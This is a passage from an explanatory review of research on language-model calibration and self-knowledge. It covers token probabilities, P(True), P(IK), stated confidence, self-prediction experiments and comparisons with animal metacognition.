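Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured how much of the damage comes from post-training itself and how much from the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. They gave the assistants lettered MMLU questions first as plain text, as for a base model, and then in chat format:

| Model | Base model ECE | Assistant ECE, plain text | Assistant ECE, chat | Assistant error rate, chat |
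|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

On average, post-training added 0.131 to the ECE and the chat format added another 0.027, even though accuracy rose at both steps. Both Gemma assistants have an ECE almost equal to their error rate, which is the ECE they would have if they gave every answer they chose a probability of 100%. The Llama assistants' ECE is only about half their error rate.

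The chat format also affects how a model rates a given answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed an answer in the assistant's turn, P(True) was 16 points higher on average than when they placed the same answer in the user's turn.

Overconfident probabilities can still separate right answers from wrong ones. *Know When You're Wrong* tested five open assistants on seven tasks. For tasks with labels, it used the labels' probabilities. For the others, it asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". Average AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.81, while average ECE ranged from 0.11 to 0.26. Confidence was often near 0 or 1, as expected if reward training had sharpened it. Poor calibration isn't inevitable after post-training, though, since the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 had ECEs of only 0.016 to 0.086 on the four tasks with labels.

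In the same paper, a further round of supervised fine-tuning on the smaller Qwen3 assistant lowered average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. More reinforcement learning or DPO on the same data made the confidence less reliable. These results support the explanation based on log loss, but the training data covered all seven tasks in the test, so they don't show that the improvement carries over to unfamiliar questions.

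All the models in these two studies have published weights and at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial assistants.

### Token probabilities after a chain of reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of the answer then depends on that reasoning as well as on the question. For a question *x*, an answer *a* and a reasoning text *r*,

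$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at a problem lead to the answer 42 and 40% lead to 36. Once the model has written "so the total is 36" in one attempt, it might give 36 a probability of 0.99 when it states the final answer, although the probability of 36 across all attempts is still about 0.4. The 0.99 shows that the model is copying its own conclusion correctly, but it is very little evidence that the conclusion is right.

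Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found this effect in models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model misread a 2-inch length as 3 inches. Its probability for 3 rose sharply as the written reasoning converged on that number, and ended higher than when the model answered without reasoning. Across several models, reasoning usually improved accuracy but made answer-token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The effect was stronger in a version of Qwen3-VL trained to reason than in one that answered directly. Confidence was lower on average when the reasoning was longer, so length alone can't explain the overconfidence.

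*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that confidence scores based on token probabilities stayed above 0.8 whether the final answer was right or wrong. The scores' calibration error grew with each reasoning step. The study labeled every step by whether the final answer was correct, so its results can't show whether the individual steps were correct.

The probabilities of the tokens within the reasoning carry more information. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) scores how peaked the distribution is at each token, averages the scores, and finds higher averages in correct attempts than in incorrect ones. The average can hide a short passage where the model was very uncertain. It can also only rank attempts, because it isn't a probability of being right.

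Agreement between separate attempts avoids the problem of copying, because each attempt starts from the question. Welch and colleagues found that the share of ten attempts that gave the same answer remained a good way to rank answers, and often became a better one with reasoning. But when Nakkiran and colleagues had assistants reason through maths problems, this share was poorly calibrated. It was too low on grade-school problems and too high on harder ones.

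Even a perfectly calibrated reasoning model would need two different confidences. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a model will solve a problem, which it can estimate before reasoning, from the chance that a particular answer is right, which also depends on the reasoning behind that answer. If 60% of attempts succeed, the correct confidence before an attempt is 0.60. Afterward, it might be 0.95 if the model checked its result by a second method, or 0.20 if its reasoning contradicted itself.

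## Can a model use its own uncertainty?

A model has no direct access to its output probabilities, although an observer can read them. The network's last layer computes the probabilities, a program outside the network uses them to draw one token, and only that token goes back in as input. If the toy model answers "Sydney", which had a probability of 24.5%, the next step starts from text that ends in "Sydney" but doesn't show that the word was an unlikely choice.

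Some of the information may survive inside the network. When a transformer processes a new token, its attention heads can read the vectors that every layer except the last produced for earlier tokens. Those vectors helped determine the earlier distributions, so they may contain a signal that tracks how uncertain the model was. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, considers such an upstream signal plausible. The entropy neurons in the last layer cannot contribute to it, because attention heads processing later tokens cannot read their output.

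A model can also get information about its uncertainty from text. If its prompt includes several answers it has given to the same question, it can estimate its uncertainty from how much they agree. But anyone else who reads the answers can do the same. Experiments therefore have to test both whether a model can estimate its chance of being right and whether the estimate contains anything that another model couldn't work out.

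### Judging a finished answer

Kadavath and colleagues had base models judge their own answers. A model first answered a question at a temperature of 1. The researchers then put the answer into a new prompt and asked whether it was true, in the format they had already used for answers taken from tests. P(True) is the probability of the option labelled "True". In a second version, the prompt also listed five answers the model had given, including the one to be judged:

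| Part of the prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Who was the third president of the United States? |
| Five sampled answers | Jefferson (twice), Monroe, Adams and Washington |
| Answer to be judged | Monroe |
| Options | (A) True, (B) False |

The tests covered trivia, arithmetic, programming, school maths problems with written solutions (GSM8k), and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the missing last word of a passage. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall. This difference grew with model size, so larger models were better at judging their answers, even though those answers were harder to judge.

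The calibration of P(True) depended on the examples in the prompt. With a fixed prompt containing six hand-written examples of mixed kinds, which Kadavath and colleagues nonetheless call zero-shot, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated. It was typically close to 0.5, and on arithmetic it was above 0.5 for nearly every answer, right or wrong. Putting twenty examples from the test itself in the prompt made P(True) reasonably well calibrated.

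Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC, possibly because labelled examples show how often the model is right on a given test. If 6 of the 20 proposed answers are labelled "True", the model can lower its average P(True) towards 30% without getting better at detecting which answers are wrong.

Listing the five sampled answers in the prompt improved P(True) considerably on questions with short answers, but less on programs and written maths solutions. In the example, the model gave Jefferson twice and Monroe once, so the list roughly shows its answer distribution. Two programs seldom match word for word, which may be why the list was less useful there. The improvement shows that the model can use evidence of its uncertainty when the prompt contains it, but doing so doesn't require access to internal signals.

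Models of every size also classified answers as correct or incorrect more accurately when the answers came from smaller models than when they came from larger ones. Obvious mistakes are easier to detect than plausible ones, and a model is likely to rate its own mistakes as plausible. Kadavath and colleagues add that a model has no explicit way to distinguish tokens it wrote from tokens someone else put in the prompt.

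### Predicting success before answering

A model that judges whether James Monroe was the third president is judging a claim about the world, even when the model proposed that answer. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before they gave one. This is a prediction about the model itself, because it concerns whether that particular model will answer correctly.

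For each trivia question, the model produced 30 answers at a temperature of 1. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The researchers added an output layer, called a value head, which gives a single probability, P(IK), at the end of the question. They trained it with log loss, which for this question is lowest when P(IK) is 2/3.

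The training adjusted the whole network as well as the new head. P(IK) therefore differs from the hidden-state probes described earlier, which leave the network unchanged, and may depend on information the network acquired during this training.

A high P(IK) doesn't always mean knowledge, either. Owain Evans pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could be right about three quarters of the time by picking numbers at random, since 74 of the 100 are composite.

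These are the results for the largest model. The four training tasks are trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python programming:

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
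| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions and separated those the model could answer from those it couldn't. Much of this ability did not carry over to LAMBADA, where AUROC fell to 0.606. P(IK) was generally far too low on LAMBADA passages, which made its Brier score 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get. Training on all four tasks corrected this.

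The AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic may be less impressive than it looks, because the model could reach it by recognising long calculations. The problems range from "What is 4 plus 9?" to products of three-digit numbers, so a person who had never used the model could rank many of them by difficulty.

P(IK) also changed when the prompt included relevant information, although the training used only questions without supporting material. On a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model's P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Across TriviaQA, relevant articles raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones.

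Hints had a similar effect on GSM8k problems. P(IK) generally rose as the prompt revealed more of a correct solution. Incorrect solutions led to a lower P(IK) than correct ones, though they still misled the model to some extent. P(IK) fell when the hint belonged to a different problem.

These changes show that P(IK) isn't a fixed difficulty rating for each question. They are weaker evidence that it measures the model's own state, since an outside observer would also expect a model to do better when given the right article. Part of the increase could come from overlap in wording between the question and the article. Articles on the right subject that omit the answer would help test this.

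### Stating confidence on arithmetic problems

An observer has to read P(True) and P(IK) from the network. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained the largest GPT-3 model to write its confidence after its answer, such as "61%". Their test, CalibratedMath, has 21 kinds of arithmetic problem, subdivided by the number of digits and the way the numbers are written.

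The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 examples, mostly additions and subtractions. Each consisted of a question, GPT-3's answer and a confidence equal to GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. They then tested the model on a set of multiplication, division and related problems, and on a set of questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. The second set was much easier for GPT-3 than the training problems.

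They compared the stated confidence with two measures based on token probabilities. One was the normalised probability of the answer itself, which needed no training. The other was the probability of "True" after the answer, from a model trained on whether each answer was right. A constant confidence, chosen to give the best score on the training problems, served as a baseline. The calibration error uses bins with equal numbers of answers, and all figures are in per cent:

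| Measure | Brier score, several right answers | Calibration error, several right answers | Brier score, multiplication and division | Calibration error, multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Answer probability | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "True" | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

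Stated confidence was clearly best on questions with several right answers. But this comparison puts the answer probability at a disadvantage. If a model asked for a prime below 208 picked one of the 46 at random, it would always be right but would give each answer a probability of about 2%.

On multiplication and division, where each question has one right answer, both measures based on token probabilities did better than the stated confidence. The stated confidence had about the same Brier score as the constant and more than twice the calibration error. The margins are uncertain because Lin and colleagues elsewhere report Brier scores of 29.0 and 12.7 for the stated confidence on the two sets. With those scores, it would beat the constant on both sets but still do worse than the token probabilities on multiplication and division.

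The researchers argue that GPT-3 had learned to express uncertainty it already represented. A simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format did worse than GPT-3's stated confidence on both sets. Fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as the full training, which suggests that GPT-3 didn't have to learn the relevant features from scratch.

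But the training labels did not depend on whether a particular answer was right. Every problem of the same type had the same label, so GPT-3 might give a right answer low confidence merely because most problems of that type were hard for it. It could match the labels by recognising the type of problem and recalling how difficult that type was. This may require richer features than a count of digits, but the model wouldn't need to detect uncertainty about the answer it had just given.

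### The model's own knowledge or the question's difficulty

A model could predict its own success accurately just by recognizing questions that are hard for every model. To separate this from knowledge of a particular model, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. Model A had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. Each then learned to predict P(IK) for its own trivia answers.

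The test focused on questions that only one of the models answered correctly, 650 for A and 826 for B:

| | Only A is right | Only B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) from A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) from B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave a higher average P(IK) to the group of questions it could answer itself. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have given the higher average to the same group. But the differences are only 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B, so most of what P(IK) measures on these questions seems to be common to both models.

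Even this difference doesn't require access to an internal signal. Suppose A is good at sports and B at music. The labels used to train A's P(IK) would show that A usually answers sports questions correctly, and any capable model could learn that pattern from those labels.

A second experiment addressed this by exchanging the training data. The researchers trained both models to predict A's success, and separately trained both to predict B's success. If a model has useful information about itself beyond the labels, A should be better than B at learning to predict A, and B should be better at learning to predict B. These are the AUROCs:

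| Starting model | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

B had an advantage of 0.026 when predicting itself, while A had essentially none. Kadavath and colleagues call the results mixed but encouraging. With only two models, the pattern is hard to interpret. The numbers would be almost exactly the same if each model had an advantage of 0.013 when predicting itself and starting from B added 0.013 whichever model was being predicted.

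### Predicting its own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, applied the same comparison to newer models and to behaviour that is easier to define than knowledge. They asked a model to predict something about how it would respond to a certain prompt, such as the second character of its response or whether it would choose an even number. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They then ran the prompt separately and checked the prediction.

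They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained other models on the same examples, and tested them all on kinds of prompt not included in the training. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model overall, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More training data did not close the gap.

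Uncertainty was part of what the models predicted. Suppose a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A calibrated prediction of the second character would give "a" 70% and "e" 30%. For one set of prompts about animals, self-prediction training lowered the average error in Llama's predicted distribution from 23.0 to 8.7. Training a different model on the same facts lowered the error only to 21.3. The training examples contained only each model's most likely response, so they gave no direct information about the probabilities of other responses.

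In a further test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new examples of predicting itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. Memorised facts about the old model wouldn't make its predictions match the new behaviour more often than the old.

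Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its own response. Middle layers might compute the word it would write, such as "Fuji" after "Near the summits of Mount", and later layers might extract its second character. A similar process could turn uncertainty about an answer into a stated confidence. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed on properties of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story, because the network can't compute a whole story before writing the first token.

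The advantage disappeared in a case closer to everyday use. The researchers trained models to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

### Negative results from near-identical models

A model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two models differ. GPT-4o has a different architecture and training from Llama, so it may process the same prompts differently. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and propose a stricter test. A model that can introspect should predict itself better than a near-copy of it does, not just better than an unrelated model does.

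They tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, including versions of the same model trained from different random starting values. They compared the probabilities each model gave to two sentences that differ in grammar. They also asked the model which sentence was acceptable and measured how strongly it favoured one over the other. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, the answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities from another version of the same model.

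The researchers found no such advantage. A model's answers tended to agree more with the probabilities of similar models, but after the researchers controlled for similarity, its answers matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The models usually chose the right sentence by either method, so they had understood the questions. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result.

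These findings conflict less with *Looking Inward* than they appear to. Song and colleagues did not train their models in self-prediction, and the models in the earlier study also predicted themselves poorly before such training. A natural next test would be to train a near-copy of Llama to predict Llama's behaviour. If it did so as well as Llama predicts itself, Llama's advantage would come from the similarity of the networks and would not show that Llama has access to its own state.

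Song and colleagues acknowledge that a null result can't exclude introspection in other settings or in larger closed models. They measured preferences between sentences and words, not confidence in answers to factual questions. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites newer papers on the wider question, including Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent introspection in AI is content-agnostic* and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's *Can LLMs introspect? A reality check*.

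### Acting on confidence

Training a model to report confidence can teach it what a report should look like. Ackerman avoided reports by adapting experiments on animals, which can't describe their uncertainty but may decline a difficult trial. In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and the goal is to get as many right answers as possible as a team. The prompt includes the teammate's record on 50 earlier questions. A model that can use its uncertainty should delegate the questions it is likely to get wrong.

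The questions covered graduate-level science and obscure facts, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. The models were assistants released in 2024 and 2025. Each model first answered all the questions outside the game. This showed which questions it could answer and, for some models, how widely its probabilities were spread.

A model could also delegate because a question looks difficult. Ackerman therefore used partial correlations, which measure the relationship between two variables after removing the effect of others. He controlled for, among other things, the question's topic, its length and, where available, human ratings of its difficulty. For models whose token probabilities were available, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

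For many models, being right outside the game was still significantly related to choosing to answer rather than delegate within it, but the partial correlation was never above 0.3. This is partly because the models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with AUROCs of 0.5 to 0.75. The entropy of those probabilities predicted delegation better, with partial correlations of up to nearly 0.5. The decisions therefore followed the models' uncertainty more closely than their actual mistakes.

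Such a relationship can arise without the model using its uncertainty, because the model chooses between the answer letters and the delegation token in the same output. Suppose the delegation token always has a logit of 1.5. On a familiar question, the four answer letters might have logits of 3, 0, 0 and 0, so the first letter ranks highest. On an unfamiliar one, all four might have a logit of 1, so the delegation token ranks highest. The model delegates only the unfamiliar question, even though the delegation token's logit is the same for both.

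To rule this out, Ackerman ran a version in which selected models first chose only whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if they chose to answer. Their decisions generally still followed their uncertainty, though less closely. This is some of the best evidence that a signal related to the output probabilities can influence a separate decision. However, Ackerman inferred the signal only from behaviour and did not identify it inside a network.

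The models used the signal poorly. Cues about how hard a question looked often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's uncertainty did, and some of these cues were misleading. For instance, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, possibly because of post-training. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

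A second experiment, the Second Chance Game, tested whether a model can identify the answer it would give. Ackerman gave the model a question it had answered before and told it that its answer had been wrong, without showing the answer. To succeed, the model had to give a different answer. Since answers can change for other reasons, Ackerman compared the results with those from a neutral prompt that described the earlier answer as lost. If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 60% in the game, the increase is 40 percentage points out of a possible 80, or half.

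The best models achieved about half. Random guessing, choosing implausible options or adding noise couldn't explain how three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini) changed their answers on either set of multiple-choice questions. When they switched, they tended to choose the option that had originally ranked second. But every model for which Ackerman had token probabilities was more likely to change an answer when it had originally been uncertain, whereas a model that could reliably identify its first answer should find it easiest to do so when one option had nearly all the probability.

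## Does a calibrated output count as self-knowledge?

Experiments alone can't settle whether calibrated probabilities amount to self-knowledge, because the answer also depends on what self-knowledge requires. Early authors were fairly careful about this. Desai and Durrett wrote in 2020 that calibration offers some signal that a model "knows what it doesn't know", using the quotation marks themselves, and added that the model's mechanism may be uninterpretable. The signal helps the people who deploy the model decide which answers to check.

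Kadavath and colleagues went further, but they described calibration as a starting point, "a way to bootstrap towards self-knowledge". They listed calibration and self-knowledge as separate but overlapping parts of honesty in AI. In their sense, a model has self-knowledge if it knows what it knows and accurately predicts its own behaviour and reasoning. The paper's title makes the bolder claim that language models mostly know what they know, but this rests on the experiments with P(True) and P(IK) as well as on calibration.

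### Four conditions

Four conditions help to separate these claims. Each one assumes those above it:

| Condition | Requirement | Does an implicit readout meet it by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The confidence separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones | Usually |
| Specificity | It reflects what this model knows, beyond how hard the question is for any model | In part |
| Use | The model uses it to guide what it does | No |
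| Self-representation | The model represents it as being about itself | No |

A perfectly calibrated model can fail to meet even the information condition, because it can give every answer the same confidence. The condition requires discrimination, which means giving correct answers higher confidence, on average, than incorrect ones. Most token probabilities discriminate to some degree, including those of many badly calibrated assistants.

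Token probabilities are at least sometimes specific to a model. Suppose one model's training text often mentioned a person's birthday and another's never did. The first might give the right date a probability of 90%, while the second gives every date about 1 in 365. A general rating of the question's difficulty would be the same for both models, so it couldn't produce both figures. But models learn from similar text, so their confidence will be similar on most questions, and a calibration score doesn't measure how much of a model's confidence is specific to that model.

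The use condition corresponds to psychologists' distinction between monitoring and control. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an arctic fox, illustrates it with students who judge how much they have learned (monitoring) and stop studying when they think they know enough (control). Token probabilities affect what a model writes because a program draws each token from them, so an uncertain model gives varied answers. But this doesn't show that the model uses the probabilities to decide anything, because a loaded die also falls according to its probabilities without using them to make a decision.

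A probability of 0.70 on "B" is a prediction about the next token. It has the same form whether the text is an exam question or a recipe, and no part of it represents the model itself.

A model could still meet the last two conditions through other abilities. Ackerman's Delegate Game gave some evidence that a signal related to the output probabilities can influence a decision, and P(IK) is trained as a prediction about the model itself. But self-prediction may be a narrow skill. Binder and colleagues gave their trained models a broader test of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, and found no clear improvement over the baseline models.

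### The case for calling it rudimentary

In 2023, the philosopher Robert Long argued that language models have a rudimentary form of introspection because they can already model their own uncertainty, according to Comșa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). Long also proposed training models to predict their internal states, so he saw this capacity as something to build on.

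One can reasonably argue that a calibrated output counts as self-knowledge. A model's confidence comes from the same computation as its answer, so it changes when the model learns something, without anyone updating a separate record of what the model knows. There is also a precedent in robotics. Comșa and Shanahan describe robots that estimate the uncertainty of their own perception and perform better as a result. They suggest that calling this introspection is less contentious because robots lack fluent language and people are less inclined to see them as human.

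But a robot that performs better because of its estimates is using them. A patch of light-sensitive cells counts as a rudimentary eye because it helps guide an animal's movement. Token probabilities that only a researcher reads have no comparable role for the model, so "rudimentary self-knowledge" better describes a model that declines questions when it is uncertain than the output probabilities alone.

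### A thermometer is also reliable

A good thermometer is almost always right, but it doesn't know the temperature. By the same reasoning, a model's confidence can be reliable without the model knowing how reliable its answers are.

Even a thermometer can be calibrated about its own errors. Suppose a digital thermometer displays a margin of error, 0.1 degrees in its normal range and 2 degrees near its limits, and the true temperature falls within that margin as often as specified. It would be odd to say that this thermometer knows its limits, because an engineer tested it and programmed the margins. So the fact that a model's confidence concerns its own answers, while an ordinary thermometer measures only the room, does not undermine the comparison between them.

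A better reply is that a language model can do much more. It acquired its uncertainty in training, it has a confidence for questions that nobody has tested, and with suitable training it can put that uncertainty into words. These are real differences, but the last depends on abilities beyond the token probabilities. The objection therefore succeeds against any argument that infers self-knowledge directly from reliability, but it doesn't show that language models lack self-knowledge. Similarly, a person's pulse is a reliable sign of exertion without being knowledge of it, and the person may still know that they are tired.

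### Uncertainty about the world

Token probabilities and P(True) resemble a forecaster's claim that there is a 70% chance of rain. That claim is about the weather, whereas "My forecasts are usually right" is about the forecaster.

The two kinds of claim can have different probabilities. Suppose a model gives the three options of every question in some group 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and these figures match how often each option is correct. The top option then has a 66.5% chance of being correct. But if a program draws the model's answer from these probabilities, the model is right only when the option drawn is also the correct one. The chance of that is

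$$0.665^2 + 0.245^2 + 0.090^2 \approx 0.51$$

So the right confidence is 66.5% for "the top option is correct" but only 51% for "I will answer correctly". To reach 51%, the model would have to account for how its answer gets chosen, which is a fact about itself. P(IK) is a prediction of this kind, because its training labels come from answers that a program sampled at temperature 1.

In psychology, Fleming and Lau (2014) draw a related distinction in *How to measure metacognition*. Type 1 performance is how well someone discriminates between states of the world, and type 2 performance is how well their confidence discriminates between their right and wrong responses. A type 2 hit is high confidence in a right response, and a type 2 false alarm is high confidence in a wrong one. For the model with four confidence levels on a hundred questions, counting only 0.95 as high gives a hit rate of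 36 out of 70, or 51%, and a false-alarm rate of 4 out of 30, or 13%. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. Fleming and Lau call type 2 discrimination metacognitive sensitivity, and treat calibration as a form of metacognitive bias.

The shared mathematics can be misleading. A person in such an experiment responds and then makes a separate judgement of their confidence. The model makes no second judgement when a researcher reads a token probability.

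Metacognitive efficiency, another of Fleming and Lau's measures, compares the evidence available for a person's confidence rating with the evidence available for their response. An efficiency of 0.7 means 30% of the evidence is lost when the person rates their confidence. Token probabilities supply both the answer and the confidence, so under the same idealised assumptions no evidence could be lost between them. The model would then score 1 because it has no separate step for rating confidence, so the score would not show that it was good at judging itself.

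A defender of the readout can reply that people also judge their certainty by thinking about the world. Someone asked whether they are sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia will probably think about Australia, not about their own mind. Uncertainty about the world can clearly be the basis for a belief about oneself. But the person still has to infer "I'm probably right" from "it's probably Canberra", and a token probability doesn't include that inference.

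P(True) comes closer to self-knowledge, because the model judges an answer after giving it. This resembles the structure of Fleming and Daw's second-order model, in which, according to *Skill and self-knowledge*, metacognitive processing is coupled with first-order processing but distinct from it. Fleming and Lau discuss a similar model in which a person draws on two correlated samples of evidence, one for the response and one for the confidence rating. Because the samples can differ, the person may doubt a correct response or trust a mistaken one. Similarly, a language model can write "Sydney" and then give "True" a low probability. But the model is judging whether Sydney is the capital, and it could do that without representing the answer as its own.

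### The difficulty of the question

A model's confidence may reflect only how hard a question is for everyone, even when it is well calibrated and has good discrimination. Suppose two models answer the same 50 easy and 50 hard questions. Each gets 45 of the easy ones and 25 of the hard ones right, though not always the same ones. Both give 0.90 to every answer to an easy question and 0.50 to every answer to a hard one. Both models are perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.74. But when only one of them answers a question correctly, their confidences are identical, so a researcher can't use them to tell which model is right. Anyone who knew which questions were easy and how accurate each model was on easy and hard ones could have assigned the same confidences.

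Fleming and Lau describe experiments that hold difficulty roughly constant, so that changes in a person's accuracy and confidence come from noise inside the person. This is hard to do with a language model because a network given the same prompt twice normally computes the same probabilities, and the variation in its answers comes from token sampling. Researchers can instead compare models that know different things, as Kadavath and colleagues did with two models' P(IK). Most of what they measured was common to both models, and a small part was specific to each.

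The objection is weaker against a broader notion of self-knowledge. In *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review of animal research, Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) point out that people may also rely on external cues when they judge what they know. A student who expects to fail a question because it is about organic chemistry is relying on a cue, but also knows a fact about themselves, that they are bad at organic chemistry. The confidences in the two-model example contain no such fact about either model beyond its overall accuracy on easy and hard questions.

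### Single answers and sets of answers

A model's confidence in one answer could be a state of the model at that moment, even though its calibration can only be assessed over many answers. A doctor's confidence in one diagnosis is such a state, although others can only assess its reliability from many diagnoses. This weakens the objection that calibration is not self-knowledge because it belongs to a set of answers, whereas a person who knows that they may be wrong usually has a particular answer in mind.

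More seriously, the result depends on which answers researchers put in the set. Fedorova and colleagues' predictor was close to calibrated on a group of security questions as a whole, but far too confident about some answers and not confident enough about the others. Good calibration on a large, mixed set is therefore weak evidence that the confidence was appropriate for any particular answer. Calibration within many subgroups would be stronger evidence, but it would not show whether the model uses the confidence or represents it as its own.

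### The same dispute about animals

Researchers have had much the same argument about animals. Smith and colleagues, among others, study uncertainty monitoring, the ability to recognise that one lacks confidence about something. In a typical experiment, a monkey takes a memory or perception test of varying difficulty and can decline a trial. If the monkey declines mostly the trials it would fail, it may do so because it knows that it doesn't know the answer. *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* gives this as the reason people sometimes decline to answer.

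The animal might instead have learned which images tend to be followed by a penalty. To make such learning harder, Smith and colleagues, among others, withheld feedback until the animal had finished several trials, then gave it all the rewards and penalties together. Other researchers tested whether animals kept declining appropriately in new tasks. Subias and colleagues report that researchers now agree that simple associative learning can't fully explain the results in primates.

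The animal may also decline by default because no answer attracts it strongly. Similarly, the model in Ackerman's game could output the delegation token by default when all the answer letters have low logits. Primate researchers addressed this by having animals bet on their success before or after the test, so that they no longer chose between declining and answering. Apes and macaques still expressed confidence and doubt accurately. Ackerman's version with two separate choices follows the same logic.

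These controls don't address Carruthers and Williams's explanation. As Subias and colleagues summarise it, an animal may respond to its assessment of a risk, or to a feeling such as anxiety, without being aware of its own uncertainty. A monkey that feels anxious about a blurred image could decline the trial without representing that it doesn't know what the image shows. Such explanations are called first-order because they require only thoughts and feelings about the situation, not thoughts about thoughts. Perner makes a related distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it.

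On the first-order explanation, a language model may meet the use condition but has no self-representation. A model in the Delegate Game might have an internal signal that rises when its answer probabilities are spread out, and training could have connected that signal to declining or hedging. This wouldn't require a representation with the content "I don't know this". This dispute doesn't arise for token probabilities alone, because there is no decision by the model to explain. Similarly, a researcher who predicted a monkey's errors from recordings of its neurons would have found a reliable sign of uncertainty, but would not have shown that the monkey monitors it.

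Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Many researchers distinguish declarative metacognition, which involves concepts of one's own mental states, from procedural metacognition, which doesn't. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* describes procedural metacognition as following simple rules, such as seeking more information about something that is hard to remember, without explicitly representing the rules. Someone who accepts the procedural kind as metacognition can count a model that meets the use condition as metacognitive, while Carruthers would require more.

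Researchers generally require the cues for either kind to be private to the animal. This would exclude a model that estimates its uncertainty from several answers listed in its prompt, since anyone else reading the prompt could make the same estimate. An internal signal that the model can use in later layers or at later tokens might qualify.

Great apes provide evidence of more flexible behaviour. In one test, an experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, sometimes in view of the ape and sometimes behind a barrier. Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas all look into the tubes more often when they haven't seen where the food went. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* argues that apes can sometimes work out that they are uncertain because they lack information, and find a way to get it. A comparable test for a language model would let it look up a document before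 answering, and check whether it does so more often for facts it hasn't learned than for equally difficult ones it has.

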